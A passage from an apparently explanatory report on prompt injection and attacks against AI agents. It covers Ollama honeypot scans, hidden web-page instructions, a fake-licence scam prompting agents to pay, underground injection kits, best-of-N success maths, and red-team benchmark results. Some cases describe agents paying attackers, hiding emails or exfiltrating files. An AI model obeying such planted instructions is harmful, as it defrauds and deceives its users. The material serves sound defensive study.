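Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from staff and outsiders, too many for its security team to inspect by hand, so it uses a language model to classify each change as benign or malicious and sends alerts to the team. According to the retrospective, the attacker opened the first pull request against datadog-iac-scanner at 05:26:25 UTC on 27 February. The workflow ran the hidden command 17 seconds later, and the alert arrived 16 seconds after that.

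The first command failed. Eighteen minutes later the attacker opened a second pull request, which set off another alert. This time the command worked, and the attacker added a harmless change on a new branch. Datadog merged a repair at 16:28, about 11 hours after the first alert. Detection within a minute was too slow to stop the code from running, and the workflow was still vulnerable at the second attempt.

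Datadog's existing permissions limited the damage, regardless of how many times the attacker tried. Organisation-wide rules prevented the workflow from changing the main branch or approving a pull request, and the workflow had no critical secrets to steal.

The signs were less direct in other repositories. In Microsoft's, a step that normally takes milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes, which suggests that the attacker's code was running. Robert, who writes about software operations, learned of the Trivy attack when an installation failed because the release had disappeared.

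The attacks came from the same account, often used the same odd branch name and, except for the prompt injections, tried to contact the same outside server. A project that received one or two pull requests had little reason to suspect a campaign, but GitHub and companies that monitor many repositories could compare attacks across projects. BoostSecurity's system flagged several of the attacks while the attacker was still preparing them in copied repositories.

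On 1 March, the day Sharma published, the Open Source Security Foundation also warned maintainers. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) advised them to watch for unusual workflow runs and token use, and to require approval before outsiders' workflows run. An approval step would have let a person stop these pull requests before any code ran, but it would also slow reviews that projects had automated to save time.

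## Scans for exposed models and instructions planted on web pages

Hackerbot-claw searched tens of thousands of public repositories and then picked a few targets. An attacker can also reach many AI systems without picking any, either by sending requests to every model server that answers on the internet or by putting instructions on a web page and waiting for agents to read them. A scan leaves a record on each server it reaches, but the victim of a planted instruction may never receive a request from the attacker.

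### Two campaigns against decoy servers

Much of the evidence about scanning comes from honeypots, decoy servers that imitate a real service and record the requests they receive. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so its owner doesn't have to separate attacks from ordinary use. However, it also records scans by search engines and security researchers.

Many of the decoys imitate Ollama, free software for running downloadable models on one's own machine. Ollama requires no password by default. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but owners often change that setting, which may let any stranger use the model. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a survey that found 152,137 exposed Ollama servers over 362 days, though not all at the same time.

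GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. It identified two campaigns among them.

The first campaign tried to make servers connect to outside addresses. Ollama can download a model from a web address that the requester supplies. The requests in this campaign supplied addresses at domains that log every visit, so a visit from the server would prove that outsiders could control its connections. This control is useful to an attacker because a server inside a company's network can often reach machines that outsiders cannot. The campaign peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours.

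The second began on 28 December and produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days, or about five a minute, all from two internet addresses. It tried at least 73 model endpoints (the access points through which a server offers models), including those for versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. GreyNoise thinks the senders were looking for misconfigured proxies. A proxy forwards requests to a commercial model using the owner's access key, so anyone who finds an open one can use the model at the owner's expense.

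### Why harmless questions are enough

The second campaign's most frequent message was "hi". Other messages were questions about how many states the United States has, which model was answering, or how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

Any sensible answer to "hi" confirms that the server is running, accepts requests from strangers and has a working model behind it. Asking the model directly may reveal its name. Small puzzles help when the model gives no name or a wrong one, because weaker models make more mistakes on them. Elzer and colleagues recorded similar puzzles, such as reversing a string of random letters. A random string also helps a scanner recognise a decoy, because a server with prepared answers won't have one for that string.

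Harmless questions also attract little attention. A content filter has no reason to block them and a model has no reason to refuse.

The traffic was still easy to recognise by other means. The first campaign used 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of its attacks had the same fingerprint, a code computed from the form of a web request. This suggests that the senders used the same tool, which GreyNoise thinks was probably the public scanner Nuclei. The second campaign repeated the same few questions thousands of times and asked for dozens of different models in quick succession, which an ordinary customer would be unlikely to do. It also used only two addresses, so a quota for each address would have slowed it severely.

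### What other decoys recorded

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, ran decoys from 22 February to 3 June 2026 and saw much the same behaviour. It counted roughly 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was online or which software version it ran, about 31,000 that read the server's list of models, and only 446 that prompted the model to identify itself. Reading the list is easier than prompting the model because many servers give the list to anyone who requests it.

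A few sources sent much of this traffic. One address sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. Another sent "hello" a total of about 23,000 times to 31 models while trying 40 access keys, including a well-known default. These two addresses, out of more than 1,400 that Zenity saw, sent about 44,000 requests, so a large request count is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

Elzer and colleagues found the same imbalance on four Ollama decoys they ran for 84 days in the summer of 2026. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. The typical address sent a decoy two or three requests, but one sent 63,690 to a single decoy. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four, so the owner of one server would have missed many of the scanners that visited the others.

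### From a scan to an attack

These counts don't measure successful attacks, because a decoy can record the questions it receives but not how many real servers answered them or what the sender did next. GreyNoise believes the second campaign was building a list of targets, because its two addresses had been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities. This inference is reasonable, but GreyNoise reports no later attack that used such a list.

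The purpose of the outward-connection requests is less clear. GreyNoise attributed its first campaign to security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who routinely use the same kind of logging domain. *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes a few dozen similar requests from three addresses in March and April 2026. Zenity Labs, which published it, leans towards a malicious explanation because other security services had already flagged the addresses. But a service may flag an address for scanning regardless of motive, and one of the three belonged to the Tor anonymity network, whose users share addresses. Elzer and colleagues later received requests with the same distinctive web address pattern. Many unrelated people using one public tool could explain all of these observations.

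The decoys also provide little evidence about attacks on agents, because most imitated model servers without tools. Zenity included decoys of OpenClaw, software for running an AI agent, but did not publish separate figures for them. Elzer and colleagues saw requests that offered the model tools for reading and writing files. But in Ollama, the sender normally supplies the list of tools and has to execute the calls, so these requests may only have tested whether the model could work in the sender's own agent.

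Elzer and colleagues observed no indirect prompt injection either. Their decoy waited for requests and never read web pages, so instructions planted on a page could not have reached it.

### How a hidden instruction reaches an agent

A web page's code contains words and rules for displaying them. A browser applies the rules, but the software that prepares a page for a model often discards them and keeps only the words. White text on a white background, which a person can't see in a browser, then reaches the model as ordinary text.

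In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested planted instructions with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them invisible to a human reader. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text. The software that prepared the page for the model dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image description. The page gave the price of a subscription as £52, but one of the instructions was to tell the user it was free.

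### How common planted instructions are

In the largest measurement of planted instructions, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

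That figure is a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently and covers few pages behind a login. Still, given that figure, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* seems premature in describing the open web as "slowly but surely filling up with 'traps'".

Two further search services brought the total to 15,387 confirmed instructions. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by purpose, sometimes assigning more than one to the same instruction:

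| Purpose | Instructions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Do not reuse this text or personal information |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Include a given word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Recommend this product or cite this page |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

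Website owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers away from their content evidently wrote many of the instructions. In the main sample, site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions on their own sites, while under 2% were in visitors' comments. Attackers were thus making little visible use of other people's websites.

Most of the instructions were copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. An attacker who plants text once may therefore reach new agents for many months.

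Google reported similar results in April 2026 after scanning several monthly archives of the public web. Most of the injections it found were pranks or attempts to promote a site in AI answers or deter AI crawlers. A few aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but Google considered them crude and saw little use of the advanced methods published by researchers. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may amount to only a few pages. The archives also omit most social media.

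### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. On plain text, the rate was 3.9% overall and 8% for small models. It was much lower when the models received the page's code, which contains clues that a passage is hidden. Part of that drop occurred only because long pages of code exceeded some models' capacity and produced errors instead of summaries.

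These models had no tools, so the test does not measure how often an agent would take a harmful action. But a low rate can still be worthwhile for the attacker if enough agents read the page. In the formula for expected loss, n × p × d, n becomes the number of times agents read the planted text. The agents' users generate those visits at no extra cost to the attacker.

### A fake licence for three dollars

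*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two operations with a clear criminal purpose. In one, the attacker built a website that looked like documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms to make it rank highly in search results. In hidden text, the attacker told agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency and returned a fake key to anyone who paid in cryptocurrency. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same attacker, each linked to a similar site. Their names refer to tasks that people might give an agent, such as booking restaurants or applying for visas.

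Zscaler tested the page on an agent that had browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, but the test involved no real money. The agent paid when running on 4 of 26 models: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that no payment matched the amount the site requested. Card payments would not appear in the wallet. Even a matching payment might have come from a person, because the page showed human visitors the same demand.

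Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A scam that takes small sums needs many victims to be worthwhile, and this method costs almost nothing per victim.

The other operation imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official one and rank it first. Two of the 26 models classified it as legitimate: GPT-5.4 when given the fake page along with other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given the fake page alone. None did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site. These results come from a laboratory test with no victims, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact".

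### Tools for sale

Criminals may soon be able to buy such text instead of writing it themselves. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools offered in closed forums in 2026, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The web page tool can also put instructions in advertisements, which might then appear on sites the attacker doesn't control.

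An attack through the calendar tool requires little from the victim. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions disguised as an agenda, and the mail program adds it to the calendar before the recipient accepts. If the recipient later asks an assistant to summarise the day, the assistant reads the instructions.

Proofpoint, a security company, calls these methods experimental and had not seen hidden text used regularly or on a large scale in emails and documents. It doubts that an agent would even process the text in one of the sample PDFs. It says uptake is slow because deceiving people still works well, so criminals have little reason to change. The advertisements are evidence of interest, but not of sales or successful thefts.

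### An experiment on a personal website

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a small test on Martin Monperrus's website that illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a planted instruction worked. From 12 to 23 April 2026, pages on the site contained one of three instructions in tiny white text. An agent following any of them would visit a logging address and include its name and a code identifying the instruction.

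The log recorded 48 outside requests. Eleven included the code, but none of those included a real name. Most of the identified senders were crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies. OpenAI's GPTBot, for instance, sent the code but left the name blank or copied the placeholder.

The write-up counts GPTBot's visits as partly carrying out the instruction. But a crawler that collects every web address it finds might have sent much the same request without any model reading the text. The write-up gives that explanation for visits by another crawler, Bytespider. The log also doesn't show how many agents read the text and ignored it, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The test ended when a third party complained to the site's hosting company.

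### Why limits on incoming requests miss planted text

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an error, and the agent finds the fake documentation, reads the hidden text and pays $3. The deployer's log of incoming requests contains only the developer's question. The attacker never contacted the agent, so there is nothing from the attacker for a quota on accounts or addresses to count. An attacker's email or calendar invitation reaches the victim's mail system, but it isn't a request to the agent either.

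Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, recommends logging content sources and tool calls, and watching for unexpected file access or outside connections after an agent reads external material. With such a log, the deployer could trace a payment to the page that prompted it and notice if several users' agents paid after visiting the same unfamiliar site.

Removing text that a person could not see would block many of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. It would not be enough against the fake licence, because the page also displayed the demand in visible text. A cap on each payment would not stop a $3 purchase either. Banker recommends human approval for every financial transaction, which would give the developer a chance to question the licence but make the agent less convenient.

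On the public web, search companies and researchers can find planted text before a particular victim's agent reads it. They can't search private inboxes and calendars in the same way, so an attack through those channels may appear only in the agent's own records.

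## How success grows with repeated attempts

In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed a planted instruction about once in sixty trials. If every attempt has the same small chance of working, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. But the low rate could also reflect a few easy goals and many that are out of reach, in which case most of the extra attempts would be wasted.

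### The formula for independent attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the shop's refund agent wrongly approves 1% of bogus claims, an attacker who files ten claims has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one refund. The chance rises to 63% with 100 claims and 95% with 300. For k attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is close to k × p as long as that product is well below one, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance.

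The formula fits a single goal that an attacker tries repeatedly in the same way. Published success rates usually average over many goals of varying difficulty, so applying the formula to them can overestimate how many goals an attacker will achieve. Suppose that, out of 100 goals, ten can be achieved on 10% of attempts and the other 90 can never be achieved. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each goal will achieve about 63 of them, when the attacker will almost certainly achieve only the ten easy ones.

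Putting an average success rate into the formula can only overstate the share of goals achieved, because attackers achieve the easy goals early and their later attempts are on goals that are harder than average.

### Fifteen successes in one scenario

A test of Claude Opus 5 shows how large the error can be. In the safety report published with the model, called a system card, Anthropic describes attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the agent looks at a screen and operates a graphical interface. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. The formula would predict successes in nine of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes were in one.

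About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario worked, so an attacker would have had an even chance of at least one success after nine tries. In the other 13 scenarios, Shade failed 2,600 times.

Shade's success rate in coding scenarios was 0.56%, almost the same as in computer use, but those successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. The formula would predict successes in 27 scenarios. An attacker with one particular goal would therefore have had a better chance in coding than in computer use.

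The gap is harder to see when both p and k are small. On a separate prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 with probability 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If attempts were independent, the 15-attempt figure would be 3.0%, or between 2.2% and 3.7% allowing for rounding of the 0.2%. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark were further from the formula, with 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, compared with the 38% expected under independence.

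With more attempts, even older models show a clear gap between the reported success rate and the rate expected if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for one, ten and 100 attempts with very strong attacks. Independent attempts with a 4.7% chance of success each would give 38% for ten attempts, close to the reported rate, but 99% for 100.

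### A scaling law for uneven goals

An attacker who makes N attempts and needs only one to work is using best-of-N sampling. Hughes, Price and colleagues popularized it as an attack on language models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their software randomly changed the letters and capitalization of a forbidden request and sent variants until the model gave a harmful answer. The success rate rose with N along a regular curve, which they fitted to their data.

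Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a curve of that kind from the differences between goals. They assumed that each goal has its own success probability, θ, which stays the same across attempts. They also assumed that θ varies across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. The average of θ is a/(a + b), and when a is small, many goals have a θ close to zero.

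A goal with success probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives U(N), the expected share of goals still unbroken after N attempts:

U(N) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N the expression simplifies to

U(N) ≈ C × N^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b).

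C does not depend on N, so a alone determines how fast the unbroken share falls. N attempts break most goals whose θ is well above 1/N and few of those whose θ is well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of goals with θ below 1/N. In a Beta distribution, the share of goals with θ below a small threshold t is proportional to t^a, which becomes N^(−a) when t is 1/N.

Feng and colleagues used a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation. With these values, one attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time on average, and C is about 1.69. The table compares this case with one in which every goal has the same 9.1% chance per attempt.

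| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved if all are equally hard | Goals achieved under the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

Under the Beta distribution, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the attacker achieve about 60% of the remaining goals. To achieve 95% of the goals, the attacker needs about 6,600 attempts at each, compared with 32 if all were equally hard. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that a smaller a slows progress further, although they write at one point that a small a means risk grows rapidly with N.

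### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The law is useful because testing a model 1,000 times on every goal is expensive. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, estimated a from the pattern of successes, and projected the unbroken share forward:

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^a,

where n is the number of attempts actually made. They then ran the full 1,000 attempts to check. Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge (the software that decides whether an answer is harmful), the projection missed the true success rate by 1.66 percentage points on average.

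A method simpler than the scaling law missed by 12.04 percentage points. It put each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts. This treats requests that had no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, although some have a success rate of one in 500 and will probably succeed before the thousandth attempt. In one combination, the true rate was 75.2%, while the simpler method predicted 63.4% and the scaling law predicted 74.3%. The scaling law's largest error was about six points.

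The experiments also showed that comparing attacks on a single attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text did worse at first than a model trained to write attacks, but overtook it at about 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

Applying the law to agents requires caution. Feng and colleagues measured harmful answers from two fairly weak models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and did not test tool calls. Their values of a and b are specific to a particular attack, model, judge and set of requests. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, then 1,000 attempts at an impossible goal will produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time.

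A Beta distribution also assumes that no goal is strictly impossible, so the law implies that an attacker will reach any goal with enough attempts. This may be reasonable for a model's refusals, but not for a check in ordinary code, such as the comparison of email addresses that Meta's recovery tool should have made. Such a check makes θ exactly zero for the attack it blocks.

### The US government's test on AgentDojo

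CAISI measured how repeated attempts affect the success of attacks on an agent with tools. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test bed from researchers at ETH Zurich, which provides the simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments mentioned earlier, each with its own tools. In every scenario, the agent is working on a legitimate task when it encounters an injection directing it to a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

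The CAISI team added more serious malicious tasks to the test bed, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. It chose five tasks to test repeated attempts. The mildest was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient, and the most severe was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand.

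The rise in success from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25, reported earlier, is much smaller than independent attempts would produce. If every attempt had a 57% chance, the attacks would fail to achieve fewer than one goal in a billion after 25 attempts. They failed to achieve a fifth, so they must have had almost no chance on some parts of the test and succeeded easily on others. CAISI found large differences between tasks on the first attempt. Attacks often succeeded in running the malicious program but seldom in stealing data.

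In the same project, improving the attack raised the success rate more than repeating it did. AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had not used to develop it. An attacker who learns from failures, as some software now does, can therefore gain far more from 25 attempts than one who repeats the same text.

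### Figures for newer models

The CAISI test used a model from 2024. For newer models, the best comparison is Gray Swan's benchmark, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results on it broken down by number of attempts. It consists of attacks people devised in public competitions that worked well across several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data or making a payment.

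In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on an enlarged set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same month, uses a nearly identical set of 1,810.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
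| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Opus 5 is at 4.8% here, compared with 2.0% in its own system card, and GPT-5.6 Sol is at 27.0%, compared with 20.0%. Both models did worse, so the added attacks are probably harder to resist. Figures from the two versions should not be mixed.

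The testing conditions also differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards enabled. The only Google figure comes from Anthropic's comparison and is for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. All of these companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for instance, have their own system card, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

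OpenAI also reports an internal test against its own automated attacker, in which GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect injection attempts and Astra resisted 99.79%. The attacker's success rate thus fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt had that 0.21% chance, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would still be 88%. It would be lower if some goals were harder to achieve than others, but the average success rate per attempt isn't enough to calculate by how much. OpenAI does account for repeated attempts when it tests jailbreaks, which aim at forbidden answers. The model passes only if it withstands all n attempts allowed.

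### Coding and computer use

Agents have often appeared more vulnerable during computer use than in other settings. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded with one attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. On the September benchmark, attack success rates against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts were 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

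Shade produced the opposite order, succeeding against Fable 5.1 on 9.26% of coding attempts but only two of 2,800 computer-use attempts. Most of that difference came from another safety measure, which can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when Anthropic's classifiers detect a possible cyberattack. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the coding test, and none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against cyberattacks thus exposed users to a model that is easier to hijack, although Anthropic found no such effect on Gray Swan's benchmark.

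Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade for coding. Like the earlier version, it practised on the 40 scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker could rarely do. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, compared with 2.68% for the earlier version under the same conditions. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker as much as a resistant model.

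Against Shade, the stronger attacker, a defence that greatly lowered the success rate per attempt gave little protection over 200 attempts. The defence was Anthropic's probes, which inspect the material an agent reads and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Turning them on cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% per attempt, but with 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade broke all 40 with or without the probes. For Fable 5.1, the rate per attempt fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, while the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36.

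A combination of defences did better in web browsing. Anthropic's "auto mode" adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. With auto mode on, none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browsing scenarios with ten attempts each. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result is weaker evidence of how well auto mode would stop an attacker who studies it.

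### Two public competitions

Companies have also paid the public to attack their models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models. They caused more than 60,000 policy violations, or about one for every 30 attempts, and achieved most of their goals within 10 to 100 queries. These results are for models from early 2025. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the benchmark built from the competition because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

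A later competition dealt only with indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tool use. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

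In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. This is harder than what many real attacks require, since an attacker who wants one large payment may not care whether the user notices afterwards. About 16% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, but only 8.5% met all the conditions.

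That 8.5% was the highest rate of any model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was at 4.8%, and the lowest rates that Dziemian and colleagues single out were those of Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Opus 4.5 (0.5%). General ability predicted little, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge but had very different attack success rates. Across all models, attackers succeeded most often in tool-use scenarios (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%).

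### Successes that keep coming

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that there was no sign of a plateau and that more effort always produced more breaks. This is compatible with the flattening curves above, which measure something different. Participants could keep attacking a scenario that had already been broken and reuse text that had worked, so their successes could increase steadily without achieving any new goals.

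The figures for Opus 4.5 fit this reading. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. The comparison is rough because participants chose what to attack and didn't spread their attempts evenly. Still, people competing for money failed to break 24 scenarios with Opus 4.5, whereas they broke every scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

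Success rates vary as much between attacks as between goals. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attack texts, and many failed the second time, even on the model they had originally worked on. But for the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded. With an average success rate of 0.5%, most texts therefore probably have almost no chance of working, while a few work more often than not. An attacker has to work to find one of those few, but then needs only one or two attempts for each further victim.

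Some texts also worked far beyond the scenario they were written for. One participant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Attacks that transfer to other models

If attacks transfer between models, an attacker can develop them on one model and use them against another. To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model and one of the easier targets, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

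Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5, so each of its transfer rates could be off by about 15 percentage points. Participants also adapted attacks that had worked on one model for use on others, which may make the attacks look more general than they are. But the difference between the two directions is too large for these problems to explain.

The direction of transfer matters for detection. An attacker would prefer to refine an attack on a downloaded model, where no provider can watch, and then send it to the real target once. The Qwen results suggest that this works poorly against the most resistant models. For those, the attacker may have to practise on a model of similar strength, whose provider can see the failed attempts. But an attack found on a strong model has a good chance of working on a weak one on the first try, and the weak model's deployer sees nothing of the search.

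### What attempts cost a real attacker

Competitors and test software can fail thousands of times without consequences. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

A simple extension of the formula shows how much detection matters. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q. The chance of succeeding before the account is lost is

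p / [p + (1 − p) × q].

With p at 1% and q at 5%, an attacker who would otherwise be sure to succeed eventually has only a 17% chance with one account. Ten accounts raise the chance of at least one success to 84%.

Whether the attack is profitable depends on the cost of replacing banned accounts. Suppose a bogus claim to a shop's refund agent costs the attacker a penny to send and a new customer account costs £2. One success takes 100 claims on average, during which the shop bans about five accounts, so the attacker spends about £11 to obtain a £40 refund. If the shop banned the account after half of the failed claims instead of one in twenty, each success would cost the attacker about 50 accounts, or £100, and the fraud would lose money even though the agent was no better at recognising bogus claims.

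Other omissions make the published rates too low. Gray Swan asked providers to switch off their filters for the competition, which helped the attackers, but it also limited attackers to one planted text and one turn of the agent. A real attacker might build up trust over several messages. Competitors also stop attacking when the prizes end. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 had failed. If those attempts were representative, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%. Willison notes that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would also fail.

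Indirect attacks add a difficulty that neither competition imposed, because the attacker gets little feedback. Participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack, knew which tool call they had to cause and could read the agent's reply. Somebody who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant has none of this information. Stolen data or a payment may arrive if the attack works, but if nothing arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the agent refused, a filter removed the text or nobody asked the assistant to open the inbox. The attacker therefore has little information for improving the next version.

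Such an attacker can still send the same email to many people, but those attempts are far from independent. If thousands of assistants run on the same model, an email that fails on one will probably fail on most, and an email that works may work on half. An average of five victims per thousand emails could come from 100 mailings of a thousand emails each, with no victims in 99 of them and 500 in the other.

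## Software that searches for attacks on agents

An attacker who gets no feedback from a stranger's assistant can build a similar one and use software to practise attacking it. AI companies and researchers use the same kind of software to find weaknesses in their own models, a process they call automated red-teaming.

### Propose, run, score, revise

The tools all follow the same loop. The software writes an injection, places it in material the agent will read, such as an email, and runs the agent on an ordinary task. It then scores what the agent did and uses the score to write the next injection.

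When the target is an agent rather than a chatbot, the software has to check the tool calls, not just whether the answer contains forbidden material. If an attacker practises on a copy of the shop's refund agent, an attempt succeeds only when the agent calls the refund tool with the attacker's card number, even if the agent has promised the refund. AgentDojo, the test bed described earlier, makes this check with ordinary code that inspects the simulated bank account or mailbox afterwards.

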